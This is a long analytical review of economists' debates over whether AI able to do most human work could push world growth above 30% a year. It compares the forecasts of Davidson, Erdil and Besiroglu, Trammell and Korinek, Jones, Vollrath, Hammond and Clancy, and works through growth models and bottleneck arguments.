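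Governments could restrict large training runs, bar AI from courtrooms and hospitals unless people supervise it, or use copyright law to deny developers data. Benjamin Jones was among those who raised regulation as an objection in comments on Davidson's report. Erdil and Besiroglu find it more plausible than it would have been a decade earlier, because AI now depends on large computing facilities that are hard to hide.

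They still rate it unlikely, because they expect controls to weaken over time. They cite two estimates of how long better algorithms have taken to double efficiency in computer vision, 9 months and 16 months. A human learns to do a job with far less energy and data than current AI uses, so in principle an AI system could too. If AI became that efficient, enforcement would require more surveillance than any government has attempted. They also think that profit and military advantage would push governments to allow AI. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, which spread despite arms control, rather than to nuclear power stations, because the incentives to build power stations were weaker.

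Their historical example is England, which from the 1780s to the 1840s banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting certain machines. Smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and the government eventually repealed the bans. The parallel is loose because the objection concerns countries that restrict AI at home, whereas England let its own factories use the machines freely and tried to keep them from its rivals.

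Military rivalry also gives countries more reason to develop AI than to let it run hospitals and courts. If the law reserved a quarter of all tasks for people and ρ were −2, the authors' formula would cap the gain in output at eightfold, which growth of 30% a year would reach in about eight years. But such laws would need to hold in every large economy, because a single country without them, growing at 50% a year, would soon make up most of world output.

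The objection about pace is that automation could take many decades if some tasks need vastly more computing power or data than others. The paper's main example of work that might be automated late is general-purpose robotics. If AI multiplied world output by 10,000 over 80 years, growth would average about 12% a year.

The better of Erdil and Besiroglu's two answers concerns computing. Automating everything would take more computing power than AI needs to have a noticeable economic effect, and the largest plausible gap they found in earlier studies was ten orders of magnitude. They think more spending, better chips and better algorithms would close that gap in 30 to 40 years at most.

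They also argue that rapid growth would arrive late even if automation were slow and steady. When every task depends on the others, automating the last few removes the final bottlenecks. If machines took over 1% of the tasks of 2020 each year, with ρ at −1 and unlimited machines, their formula gives growth of 2% in year 1, 23% in year 91, and more than 30% from year 93.

This helps them less than it appears. The ninety-third year would be 2112, but their claim is about this century. The pattern also depends on machines taking over a constant number of tasks each year. If machines instead took over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, as in the model of Aghion, Jones and Jones, growth in the same example would stay at 2% indefinitely. So the answer works only if automation reaches the last tasks on schedule, which sceptics doubt. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objection is unlikely to block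 explosive growth, though they find it more compelling than most of the others.

### Control, resources and measurement

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. If it proves very hard, companies may not want to deploy capable systems widely, or may need people to check the work. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of chatbots that cite nonexistent papers. They treat this as another limit on the share of tasks that AI can do alone. If people had to keep 25% of tasks and ρ were −2, they think alignment could plausibly block explosive growth. However, they consider both numbers pessimistic and rate the objection unlikely.

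Elsewhere in the review they use the same two numbers to argue the opposite, that the resulting gain of roughly tenfold (exactly eightfold) would be enough for explosive growth if it came within a decade. Both statements can be true, because the formula gives only the size of the gain, and its speed has to be estimated separately.

Economists have long objected that labour is not the only scarce input. Land, energy and minerals may also limit output, and factories take time to build. Erdil and Besiroglu begin with a rough base rate for new bottlenecks. Since the start of farming, growth has sped up by about one and a half orders of magnitude, and one new bottleneck, slow population growth, has appeared. They use a version of Laplace's rule (a formula for estimating the chance of an event from how often it has happened) to estimate a 40% chance that another appears before growth speeds up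 tenfold again, though one event is very little evidence for a base rate.

They then lower this figure after looking at particular resources. They calculate that energy use could grow about 1,000-fold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth. Towns and cities cover only about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which they treat as room for a hundredfold expansion. If people used land and energy no more efficiently than they do now, output could rise a hundredfold, which would allow almost 18 years of growth at 30% a year. These are physical ceilings, however, and nobody would build on all the habitable land, since some of it grows food.

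Trammell and Korinek more usefully ask how much a scarce resource would slow growth. Natural resources now earn less than 5% of income. If that share stayed at 5% and machines could do all the work, growth would settle at 20 times the rate of technological progress. Today, with capital earning about a third of income, the multiple is about 1.5. So with technology improving by 1% a year, automation would raise growth from 1.5% to 20%. Growth would stop accelerating, but it would already be close to explosive. But if resources proved hard to replace, their share of income would rise as the economy grew, and they would eventually slow growth much more. Trammell and Korinek do not expect such a hard limit in the foreseeable future.

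The objection that building things takes time is harder to dismiss. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China sustained growth of about 10% a year and peaked at 15%. Explosive growth, at 30%, would be only double that peak, and AI would help with the building. But China was catching up, and could buy or copy machines that other countries had already designed. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that growth might speed up briefly and stop before 30%, but they rate it unlikely that scarce inputs would block explosive growth.

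The last of the five is that official statistics might miss the growth. GDP leaves out much of the value of free services such as Wikipedia, and statisticians are slow to include new products. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth from 1995 to 2014. They also cite studies finding that later revisions to GDP were not systematically higher or lower than the first estimates. The revision studies are weak evidence, because a first estimate and its revision can omit the same things. Erdil and Besiroglu think measurement errors are unlikely to hide explosive growth, and add that growth hidden by bad statistics would still transform the world.

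### Four weaker objections

Erdil and Besiroglu rate the remaining objections very unlikely to block explosive growth. One is that research may prove harder than current estimates suggest. If the return to research fell well below 0.32, the loop between output and ideas might fail. They reply that cheap AI workers could still raise output quickly without new ideas. This makes the second route more important than it first seems, although its cost per worker is uncertain.

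People may also prefer that other people do some kinds of work. Audiences still watch human chess players, although computers play better. Patients may likewise prefer human therapists, and parents human teachers. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that such preferences cover 5% to 10% of current tasks. With a ρ of about −0.4, they find that output could still rise at least a thousandfold. If the share is 10% and ρ is −2, the gain would be about 32-fold. The result therefore depends heavily on ρ, which nobody has measured for the economy they describe.

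They also say they care more about military strength or chip production than about GDP. This changes the subject from the growth rate they set out to assess, though it may be sensible. Trammell and Korinek are less confident about future demand for human services. They point out that people still spend money on horses despite the arrival of the car, and that economic theory cannot predict the future price of old-fashioned services.

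Economists often point out that income per person in the United States kept growing at about 2% a year even as electricity, cars and computers changed daily life. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this as a good reason to doubt that most new technologies will bring explosive growth. They think AI is different because it could make labour accumulable, which none of those earlier technologies did. Their reply is convincing for AI that can do nearly everything, but it does not apply to AI that helps people with part of their work.

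Finally, physics limits how much anyone can produce. Aghion, Jones and Jones mention this possibility. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the Earth could support enough computing for 10^17 virtual workers, about ten million times the human population. Such distant limits matter for the far future but have little bearing on whether growth reaches 30% this century.

### How nine objections add up to even odds

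If the nine objections were independent, and each one's probability of blocking explosive growth were at the middle of its range, the chance that none of them blocked it would be only 24%. Erdil and Besiroglu reject this kind of calculation because the objections have common causes. If AI turns out to be very good at solving problems, it will find ways around several bottlenecks at once. Several of the objections also depend on tasks being poor substitutes for one another, so they would tend to fail together.

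They conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" (33% to 66%) if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives this century. By AGI they mean, roughly, AI that can do most or all of the work people now do. They call any estimate below 20% unreasonably low. Their figure assumes that the objections are correlated, which is reasonable, but they never estimate how strongly, and the assumption roughly doubles it.

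They also estimate about a 50% chance that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen by 2100. Even if the chance of explosive growth given AGI were 66%, the top of their band, AGI this century would have to be about 76% likely to match that estimate. This suggests that they are more confident that AGI will arrive than that it would cause explosive growth.

Their confidence does not seem to have changed much since publication. Epoch AI's summary announcing the review used both "about even" and "perhaps slightly better than even". The July 2024 revision says "about even". The authors warn that they have grown more sympathetic to explosive growth and may therefore deal briefly with some objections. They also concede that their models have never been tested in the conditions they are used to predict.

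### What Trammell and Korinek add

Trammell and Korinek ask when machines would substitute for workers well enough to drive growth on their own. The parameter ρ, which measures how easily machines can replace workers, is currently zero or below, so adding machines is of limited use unless workers also become more productive. If AI raised ρ above zero, adding machines could expand output even without more productive workers.

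In the simplest case, where a machine can replace a person completely, growth depends on how many machines one machine can build in a year. If that number is constant, output grows exponentially. If it rises, the number of machines might double in the first year and triple in the second. The growth rate can jump without AI inventing anything. Faster growth could make people save less, but Trammell and Korinek show that in standard models saving would fall too slowly to prevent the acceleration, unless people lose interest in extra consumption fast enough as they grow richer.

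They are more cautious about AI that automates research but not production. If production depends on a fixed number of workers, growth accelerates only if λ is greater than φ. They estimate that λ/φ is about a third for the whole economy, far below 1. At that value, automating research would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to a half. Growth could still be rapid for a while first, as spending on automated research rose sharply.

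They also consider a case in which machines can partly replace workers in production. Their condition for accelerating growth, once rearranged, is the same as Erdil and Besiroglu's. Today's values do not meet it, but full automation of production would.

Research in particular fields may yield higher returns than research in general. Trammell and Korinek calculate a λ/φ of about 5 for computer chips, assuming that the industry gained nothing from research elsewhere, and cite evidence that the figure for software is above 1. In *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Besiroglu describes a study of Stockfish, a chess program whose contributors test each proposed change by having the new version play the old one. He and his colleagues compared the number of tests with the computing power that successful changes saved, and found a return slightly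 below 1. Software improvement feeds on itself only if the return is above 1, so the two estimates imply different futures despite being close.

The survey's main results for long-run growth are:

| What machines take over | Further assumption | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production | No resource constraint | Keeps accelerating |
| Production | Resources keep a fixed share of income | Faster but steady |
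| Research | λ/φ below 1 | Faster but steady |
| Research | λ/φ above 1 | Accelerates towards infinity |
| Research | Extra researchers eventually stop helping | Faster but steady |
| Research | Rapid innovation wipes out innovators' profits | Could rise or fall |
| Both | Usual research equation | Accelerates towards infinity |

The two less familiar assumptions come from rival growth theories. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so a million extra researchers might not make progress much faster. Companies might also invest less in research if a competitor would overtake each invention within weeks. Either effect could stop automated research from causing explosive growth, but machines could still multiply in production.

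Trammell and Korinek decline to give probabilities for any of these scenarios, but they argue that full automation will probably be profitable eventually if someone can build a machine that does all human work at some fixed cost. If such a machine cost ten times as much as a worker and never got cheaper, wage growth of 2% a year would make it worthwhile after about 116 years. An economist could accept that argument and still expect ordinary growth for the rest of this century. Trammell and Korinek also write that their scenarios could arrive within decades or even years, but they don't say how likely that is.

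The surveys agree that AI able to do almost all work would probably raise growth far above modern rates, and that limited natural resources would not prevent this soon. They differ on which argument is strongest. In the Epoch AI summary, Erdil and Besiroglu pick the feedback loop between AI and scientific discovery as the strongest. Trammell and Korinek consider automated production the more reliable route and think automated research might not be enough by itself. If they are right, progress in robotics and other physical work is a better sign that explosive growth is approaching than progress in AI research.

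### Hammond's objection to the method

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, criticises this whole way of forecasting in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). He expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year. He considers Erdil and Besiroglu's review and Davidson's report useful thought experiments with limited methods.

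Hammond mainly objects that the conclusion follows trivially from the assumptions. In the models he criticises, output grows without limit if returns to accumulable inputs are just above 1, and growth fades if they are just below. This is a fair description of the simplest models, but Erdil and Besiroglu include the contribution of new ideas, so their result holds for any β above 0.68. His better point is that the 0.32 for research may not last. It comes from an economy in which people do the research, and he expects it to fall towards zero without a major breakthrough.

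He gives Qatar as an example of diminishing returns, because its supply of guest workers is almost unlimited and each additional one is worth very little. But in Erdil and Besiroglu's models the economy also builds more machines and buildings for the additional workers to use, so Qatar is a poor test of their argument.

Hammond also argues that increasing returns in one industry need not carry over to the whole economy. A pizzeria may get better at making pizza as it grows, but eventually people want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza don't help much with those. Newer growth theories support him, and they are a good reason to doubt that more AI researchers would keep speeding up technology. But Trammell and Korinek find that growth would still accelerate even if technology improved at a constant rate, as long as machines could do all the production.

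Hammond's argument about consumption is a more serious objection. He doubts that people could use so much extra output, since even a rich collector with a garage full of cars has only 24 hours in a day to drive them. He expects that profits would collapse if owners kept reinvesting their income in machines that nobody needed. This is close to the exception that Trammell and Korinek allow, in which people lose interest in extra consumption quickly enough. Such a limit seems unlikely to stop growth early, because most of the world is still far poorer than the average American, but it could matter after output had risen a hundredfold.

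Hammond prefers a theory by the economist Thomas Philippon, in which TFP rises by a roughly constant amount each year rather than by a constant percentage. In this theory, major technologies such as electricity increase the yearly amount, and then the percentage growth rate slowly declines. He expects AI to do the same. But the theory describes a period when machines could not replace most workers. If they could, even a constant yearly improvement in machines would make growth accelerate, because each improved machine could also build more machines.

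Hammond is most persuasive about institutions. He compares China's growth to a car accelerating from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, which a driver can survive, whereas going from 60 to 600 in the same time would be deadly. He thinks today's courts, property rights and regulators could not cope with 30% growth in a rich country. Neither survey has a model of how institutions would respond, and Erdil and Besiroglu mostly treat them as obstacles that strong incentives would overcome.

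So Hammond is right that these models are a weak basis for a precise probability. They are more useful for working out what would have to be true for growth to stay ordinary after machines could do all the work. Hammond offers no model of his own that caps growth, and uncertainty about the equations is as much a reason to doubt his forecast as Erdil and Besiroglu's. Their July 2024 revision kept the passages he had quoted on the feedback loop, the returns to ideas and China's growth, and did not cite his essay.

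## Davidson's 2021 report and its economist reviewers

Two years before Erdil and Besiroglu's review, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy made much the same case and sent it to growth economists for criticism. He was checking a forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who had estimated a 50% chance by 2050, and an 80% chance by 2100, of AI that would make world output grow by 20% to 30% a year. If economists had good grounds for expecting 3% growth until 2100, Cotra's estimates would have to be far too high. Davidson concluded that they did not, and that growth above 30% a year before 2100 was plausible but far from certain.

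### How he reached his probabilities

Davidson started with two conflicting trends. Output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up, but gross world product has grown faster and faster over the past 10,000 years. His colleague David Roodman had fitted a model to the longer record. The model's median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, but it also implies that the world economy should already be growing at about 7% a year, roughly double the actual rate.

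Davidson built a simpler model to correct this. It starts from the present growth rate and assumes that it will change in the future much as it has in the past. Historically, the growth rate of GWP rose by about 40% on average each time GWP doubled. Seven more doublings like that would take growth from 3% to just over 30% in about 75 years. The model draws changes in the growth rate at random from the historical record, with more weight on recent ones. It gives a median date of 2093 for explosive growth and a 30% chance that it doesn't happen by 2200.

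Davidson did not rely on either model alone, because both extend a trend that depended on population growing with output, and that link broke around 1880. But he found steady growth surprisingly hard to explain. Most theories of it require some parameter to have an exact value, and the slightest difference sends growth towards zero or infinity. He therefore took both stagnation and explosion seriously, and thought the outcome depended mainly on whether AI could replace human workers.

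Davidson put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI arriving in time at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than a third. Together these give more than 10%, the figure he considered robust. His central estimates, which are for growth in output per person, are less firm:

| Growth in world output per person, to 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| More than 30% a year for over ten years | about 30% |
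| More than 5% a year for over 20 years, without an explosion | about 8% |
| Average of 1.5% to 5% a year | about 25% |
| Average below 1.5% a year | about 40% |

In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, the blog post that introduced the report, Davidson (2021) put the probability of explosive growth at about 25%. He warned that on a different day he might say 15% or 60%. The figures add up to slightly more than 100% because he rounded them.

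These numbers depend heavily on when AI arrives. An earlier study by Davidson gave human-level AI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2100, which is too low for AI to produce a 30% chance of explosive growth. With Cotra's 80%, AI would have to cause explosive growth a little over a third of the time to reach 30%. Davidson's central estimate therefore relies on AI forecasts closer to Cotra's, although he had set out to check her forecast.

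Experts on long-run growth were far more sceptical. In the most thorough survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that annual growth per person would average no more than 6% until 2100. He pointed out that the organisers had not shown the experts ancient growth data or mentioned advanced AI, and that the experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10. The survey question could also miss a late explosion, since ten years of 30% growth and seventy years of 2% growth average only about 5% a year.

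Davidson gave more weight to a study by the economist William Nordhaus, who had looked in American data for seven signs that computing was leading to explosive growth. Nordhaus found only two, and if those trends continued at the same pace, explosive growth would arrive around 2100. Davidson thought this made explosive growth before 2040 less likely but did not rule it out in the second half of the century.

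The economists who commented were Dietrich Vollrath, Paul Gaggl and the two Joneses. Korinek, Trammell and the economist Jakub Growiec reviewed a draft in depth. Davidson thought 30% growth less likely than not, though Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* calls it his "startling prediction". Benjamin Jones thought such growth very unlikely, and his exchange with Davidson had two rounds.

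### The argument from past accelerations

Jones agreed that growth had sped up enormously. If incomes had always grown as they have since 1870, earlier generations would have been too poor to survive, so incomes must have been nearly flat for most of history.

Jones objected to Davidson's argument that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise, to 30%, would have some precedent. He said the ratio depends on an ancient growth rate that nobody knows. If the rate was 0.03%, growth has risen a hundredfold, and by the same reasoning there is a precedent for 300%. If it was zero, the ratio is infinite. But growth rose by about 3 percentage points whichever of these rates is right. Jones concluded that the past is good evidence that growth can rise by 3 points, but no evidence that it can rise by nearly 30.

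Davidson answered with an imaginary conversation between economists in 1600 about whether growth could ever reach 3%. One points out that it has already risen tenfold, from 0.03% to 0.3%. The other wrongly doubts that it could reach 3%, making Jones's objection and adding that an economy doubling every 25 years would be crazy. Davidson also suggested a rule that the ancient rate must be one that human societies had sustained while GWP doubled several times.

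This rule removes the infinite ratio, because an economy that never grows never doubles, but it does not single out a tenfold rise. At 0.03% a year, GWP doubles in about 2,300 years, so it can double three times in 7,000 years. The rule therefore allows 0.03% as well as 0.3%. Davidson can describe the hundredfold rise as two tenfold steps, but the data don't show where one step ends and the next begins.

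Jones and Davidson also used different measures. Jones meant income per person, which hardly grew in ancient times, while Davidson meant gross world product, which did grow because better technology fed more people. Davidson therefore had a ratio to work with that Jones suspected didn't exist.

The conversation in 1600 is persuasive partly because Davidson chose the date. An economist who made the tenfold argument in 1900, when growth was already about 3%, would have seen no sign of being right more than a century later. Davidson notes that growth seems to have slowed in the thousand years after 1 CE. A few successes picked in hindsight show that "it has never happened" is a poor reason to rule something out, but they don't show how likely the next jump is.

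There is also less reason to expect another acceleration if growth sped up in a single step, the Industrial Revolution, rather than gradually. Most of the papers Davidson found on very long-run growth describe a single step. For the gradual view, he cites the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had no contact with one another after about 10,000 BC. By 1500, their levels of technology ranked in the same order as their original populations, which would happen by chance one time in 120. This is some support for the idea that more people produce more ideas, but five regions are few, and they differed in much besides population. Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed the report, had analysed the ancient data at greater length than Davidson and reached a different conclusion about whether growth was speeding up before the Industrial Revolution.

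Davidson told Jones that he agreed with the direction of the criticism and was now less inclined to rely on the argument. He still thought it a good answer to anyone who dismisses 30% growth because it sounds crazy, and it works for that limited purpose. His case for explosive growth does not need the argument, because many models designed to explain growth since 1900 also produce explosive growth once he adds AI that replaces workers. The criticism is more damaging to the model that gave 2093, which consists entirely of ratios between past growth rates.

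Besiroglu used the argument again two years later in a debate with Clancy, saying that past accelerations in growth, some of them to double-digit rates, were a good reason to give another one some chance. Clancy replied that earlier transformative technologies had left American growth at about 2%. They were extending the same two trends Davidson had started with.

### What 25 years at 30% would mean

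Jones also tried to picture growth of 30% a year, which he calculated would make people 1,000 times richer after 25 years. Americans now have about 100 times the income a person needs to avoid starving, so those 25 years would have to contain ten times all the progress in human history. When aeroplanes replaced horses, airports largely replaced stables. The next change would have to be bigger, perhaps to underground trains that cross the United States in a minute, and it would make airports, aircraft and pilots' skills worthless within a few years.

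Jones rounded the doubling time down to 2.5 years. At exactly 30% a year, income would rise about 700-fold in 25 years and reach 1,000 times its starting level after a little more than 26. The rounding hardly affects his argument, but "ten times over" is misleading because it comes from dividing 1,000 by 100, although growth compounds. A hundredfold rise takes 6.6 doublings and a 700-fold rise takes 9.5, so the 25 years would contain about 1.4 times the proportional gain of all history. Davidson made a different correction, pointing out that for thousands of years progress went mostly into larger populations, and Jones accepted this.

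Davidson then argued that people could become much richer by having more of what already exists. Some people consumed over $1 million a year, while average output per person worldwide was about $10,000. If AI let everyone consume that much, world output would rise a hundredfold, which would take about 18 years at 30% annual growth. He claimed this would not need much new infrastructure.

That claim is hard to believe. A life that costs $1 million a year includes large houses, a lot of travel and many hours of other people's work, and providing it for billions of people would require building on an enormous scale. But Davidson's example shows that a hundredfold gain is possible without new inventions, which Jones's one-minute trains had seemed to require.

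Jones replied that models of AI and growth are about the most advanced economies, whereas Davidson was now talking about poorer people catching up. Most countries do not make full use of existing technology, and economists usually blame weak property rights, corruption and conflict. Jones had seen no argument that AI would fix these. Davidson answered that poor countries are also short of skills, that skilled people who move there typically earn high salaries, and that AI could supply the same skills cheaply.

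Davidson has a reasonable case for some catch-up growth, but not for a hundredfold gain. Output per person in the United States was then roughly six times the world average, so raising every country to the American level would account for about seven years of growth at 30%. The rest of the gain would require making Americans much richer too, which is the case Jones had been discussing.

Another reviewer wondered how much people could consume, and took as an upper limit $4 billion a year, roughly the amount by which Bill Gates's wealth had recently grown. Starting from an average of about $23,000, everyone would reach that limit after 46 years of 30% growth, compared with around 600 years at 2%. The reviewer found a few decades of explosive growth conceivable, but doubted that growth would keep accelerating after that. An increase in wealth is a poor measure of consumption, and people may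 stop wanting more well below $4 billion. Even a limit of $1 million would allow 14 years of 30% growth.

Jones's view also depended on how long the growth would last. A century of 30% growth would multiply income about 250 billion times, which he considered practically the same as a singularity. He found a limited period, such as a decade, more plausible. Davidson agreed that longer periods were less plausible. His central estimate covered any period of 30% growth longer than ten years, so the two may have been closer on this point than their opening positions suggest, although Jones never gave a probability.

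### Harvesters, cars and colliders

Bottlenecks were Jones's main reason for doubt. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine. Yet such machines now add little to GDP, because they have made corn so cheap. Agriculture has shrunk from about half of the economy to a couple of percent. Computing power per dollar has grown by more than 30% a year, while American productivity growth has, if anything, slowed. Jones expected the Baumol effect to shrink the economic share of whatever AI was good at in the same way, limiting its contribution to growth.

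Davidson replied that expert work is scarce, so AI could add a great deal before such work became so cheap that more of it added little. An AI system that learned medicine, law or teaching could be copied as often as people wanted. AI could also guide a plumber or a factory worker through a job in real time.

Jones saw no reason for any delay, since prices fall as soon as supply grows. He had also calculated that if AI made half of all tasks infinitely productive, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson's calculation for the same case gave a fourfold rise. Each thought he was using a standard value for the substitution parameter ρ. Davidson used −0.5, while Jones's 50% gain corresponds to about −1.7.

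| | Jones's result | Davidson's result |
|---|---|---|
| Value of ρ | about −1.7 | −0.5 |
| Output if AI does half of all tasks without limit | 1.5 times | 4 times |
| Time this would take at 30% a year | 1.5 years | 5.3 years |
| Share of tasks AI must do for ten years at 30% | 99% | 73% |

The table assumes that people keep doing the remaining tasks exactly as before. If displaced workers moved into those tasks, the shares in the last row would fall to 81% and 58%. So on either value, automating half the economy would not by itself sustain explosive growth for the ten years that Davidson's central estimate requires.

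Davidson's argument does not require prices to lag, however. If ρ is −0.5 and AI quadruples the output of half of all tasks, those tasks' share of spending falls from a half to a third, but total output still rises by 78%, with the fall in price already included. Jones's objection about timing therefore fails. His objection about size depends on a parameter that neither of them had measured.

Jones also doubted that more machines would help much even with tasks that AI can do. Self-driving cars would save the driver's labour, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town sooner, and might cause traffic jams. Faster travel needs a new kind of vehicle. He thought more equipment would also add little to mending a broken bone or eating a nice meal.

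Davidson replied, without discussing the cars, that AI workers could turn to whatever people still valued, perhaps by inventing treatments that extend human life to a thousand years, or by designing robots and using them for construction. He also argues in the report that the economy contains a huge number of essential tasks, and none has yet permanently limited productivity. That is fair evidence that people find ways around bottlenecks, but they have done so at ordinary growth rates. Jones's example also slightly understates the benefit of self-driving cars, since a passenger who can work or sleep on the way gains something even if the trip is no faster.

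Growth that depends on invention also depends on experiments. Jones argued that any set of observations fits infinitely many theories, so scientists need new observations to choose between them. An AI system that needed a bigger Large Hadron Collider to test its theories would have to wait a long time for the result.

Davidson considers unforeseen bottlenecks, including slow experiments, one of the strongest objections to his view. He notes that fundamental physics could continue at its present pace as long as other fields sped up enough, which addresses the collider example but not drug trials. In the report he gives less than a 50% chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, but he admits to having spent very little time on the question, though much of his forecast depends on it.

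The last obstacle was political, as Jones expected doctors, lawyers and public-sector unions to resist being replaced. Davidson suggested that AI could do most of the work while a qualified person gave legal approval, but Jones replied that this person would then be the bottleneck. Davidson agreed that resistance could delay explosive growth significantly, but he did not think it could prevent it forever, because a single region that allowed full automation would outgrow the rest. Erdil and Besiroglu later gave the same answer to the objection about regulation.

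### Vollrath's review

Vollrath looked at what people want to buy. People want both shoes and live concerts, and extra shoes do not make up for a lack of concerts. If productivity grows by 50% a year in one such product and 10% in the other, the first product's share of spending shrinks through the Baumol effect, and total productivity growth falls towards 10%. If the rates were 100% and zero, total growth would eventually fall to zero, and this would happen sooner if the first product improved faster.

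Vollrath's main question about Davidson's report was how widely explosive growth would spread, because he found it unbelievable that AI would improve every product at the same rate.

Adding numbers to his example shows how long a burst of growth could last. Suppose people at first spend equally on the two products, ρ is −0.5, and output of one product doubles every year while output of the other stays constant. Total output grows by 37% in the first year, 13% in the fifth and 2.5% in the tenth, and it never reaches four times its original level.

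Davidson discusses the same problem in the report, using human carers as his example of work that machines might never take over. He accepts that carers would eventually account for most spending and hold back growth, but while they were still a small part of the economy, everything else could grow explosively. How much total output can grow depends on the slow products' initial share of spending. If they begin with half of all spending, as in the example above, output can rise at most fourfold. If they begin with 5%, the limit is 400-fold, enough for more than 20 years of growth at 30%. Davidson's argument therefore works even if AI improves some products less than others, as long as those products begin with a very small share of spending.

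He also doubts that spending on automated products would shrink towards zero, because a country that let its military spending on them shrink this way would lose power to its rivals. Military competition could keep such spending up, but the resulting GDP growth would come from weapons rather than from the therapy, teaching and medicine that he described to Jones.

In his last comments to Jones, Davidson distinguished the output that people consume from a wider total that also includes what AI systems and robots consume. Korinek's review had raised the possibility of such machine consumption. Davidson thought the wider total could plausibly grow at 30% a year for longer. Vollrath's argument would not apply to this total, because the argument rests on what people want to buy. But Jones had been writing about income per person and the standard of living, and both could grow slowly during a boom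 in which machines supplied other machines.

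## The debate between Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu

Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu also argued mainly about bottlenecks when they debated explosive growth in the spring of 2023. They wrote to each other in a shared document over a few months, and the magazine Asterisk published the exchange that June. Clancy announced an audio version in which they perform their own parts and then talk for another 40 minutes.

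Besiroglu framed the debate around AI far beyond GPT-4 that could do most or all of the tasks people do, such as running a company, designing experiments or directing a film. He thought such AI was about 80% likely to arrive this century, but the two assumed it would arrive and debated only its effect on growth. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65%. Clancy put it at 10% to 20%, depending on his mood, with most of that near the lowest growth rate that would count as explosive. Clancy still thought AI was very likely to speed up growth, so they disagreed mainly about how much.

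The distinction between "most" and "all" in "most or all" is important because the model Clancy relied on also produces explosive growth if AI can do everything, but growth may stay steady if AI can do only most things. Clancy's announcement describes AI that can do any mental work, which leaves out building, farming and nursing unless capable robots are also available. Besiroglu later told Hear This Idea that people could do roughly 30% of American work remotely, and that automating only that work would not be enough for many of his arguments.

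### Why growth could stay at 2%

Besiroglu began with the feedback loop between output, workers and ideas. Clancy agreed that this fairly described the standard models, then responded by applying Aghion and colleagues' task model to research.

Suppose a new technology requires an enormous number of tasks, such as forming theories, running experiments and working out how to manufacture the result, and none can be skipped. If machines take over half of the tasks and the people who did them stop working, technology advances no faster, because the other half take as long as before. If those people retrain for the remaining tasks, each task gets twice as many workers and takes half the time. So even if the machines finished their half instantly, the pace of progress would only double.

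Clancy also assumed that invention gets harder, so that every task needs 1% more hours each year to keep growth at 2%. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, the people they displace increase the workforce on each remaining task by 1%. The two changes cancel out, so growth stays at 2%. This resembles the twentieth century, when machines took over a lot of work and growth did not speed up.

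The 1% has to mean 1% of the tasks people still do, since growth would speed up if machines took over 1% of the original tasks each year. Clancy's wording in the debate could mean either.

Clancy makes this point more clearly in an earlier explainer, *What if we could automate invention?*. In his example, machines take over 2.3% of the remaining tasks each year and the number of inventors grows by 0.7%, so the workforce on each remaining task grows by 3% a year and doubles every 23 years. Each step up in technology takes twice as much work as the last, so every step takes 23 years, even after a century, when people do only a tenth of the original tasks. He contrasts this with a world in which robots do all the inventing and each step lets society build ten times as many of them. If one step took a century, the next three would take 20 years, four years and less than one year.

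Aghion and colleagues have a more general version. If machines take over a share θ of the remaining tasks each year, and the number of researchers grows at a rate n, then effective research effort eventually grows at the rate

n + θ × (1 − 1/ρ)

Clancy assumed that tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, which makes 1/ρ zero, so research effort grows at n + θ. At ρ = −0.65, the value in Epoch AI's GATE model, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year would add 2.5 percentage points, rather than 1, to the growth of research effort. Technology would improve faster, but still at a steady rate.

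His numbers are only illustrations. With the return to research estimated for the American economy, 2% growth would require more researchers or faster automation than in his example.

Steady growth is also only one of the cases that Aghion and colleagues consider. When they apply the model to the production of goods, the simplest case with steady growth requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress. They call this "too extreme", because people also build better machines. In one of their simulations, automation keeps capital's share of income constant while other technology improves by 2% a year, and growth speeds up for 150 years. They say economists don't yet know how automation responds to research. Clancy reasonably chose the case that fits the past century, but that fit does not show that AI will follow the same path.

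By Clancy's account, explosive growth would require either much faster automation or the automation of everything. Aghion and colleagues found one exception. If ρ is zero instead of negative, output can explode once machines do enough of the tasks in production and research, even if people keep the rest. (Charles Jones's annotated copy marks the last step of the printed proof as wrong and points to a correct proof by Trammell.)

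### How much partial automation could add

Besiroglu accepted that bottlenecks exist but thought Clancy overestimated their severity. If AI did 75% of all tasks, he conservatively guessed, a tenfold increase in digital workers might have the same effect as doubling the number of human workers, and he expected increases at least that large. For Clancy to be right, roughly a quarter or more of all tasks would have to resist automation. Even then, Besiroglu thought output could rise by a factor of 10 to 100, so automation would also have to take about a century for growth to stay ordinary.

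The model of Aghion and colleagues shows where such gains come from. Let β be the share of tasks that machines do (a different β from the one in Erdil and Besiroglu's condition for accelerating growth). If K machines are spread evenly over their tasks and L workers over the rest, and other technology stays the same, output is

Y = [β × (K/β)^ρ + (1−β) × (L/(1−β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Now suppose the supply of machines is unlimited. Because ρ is negative, a huge number raised to the power ρ is close to zero, so the machines' term disappears and leaves

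Y = L × (1−β)^(1/ρ − 1)

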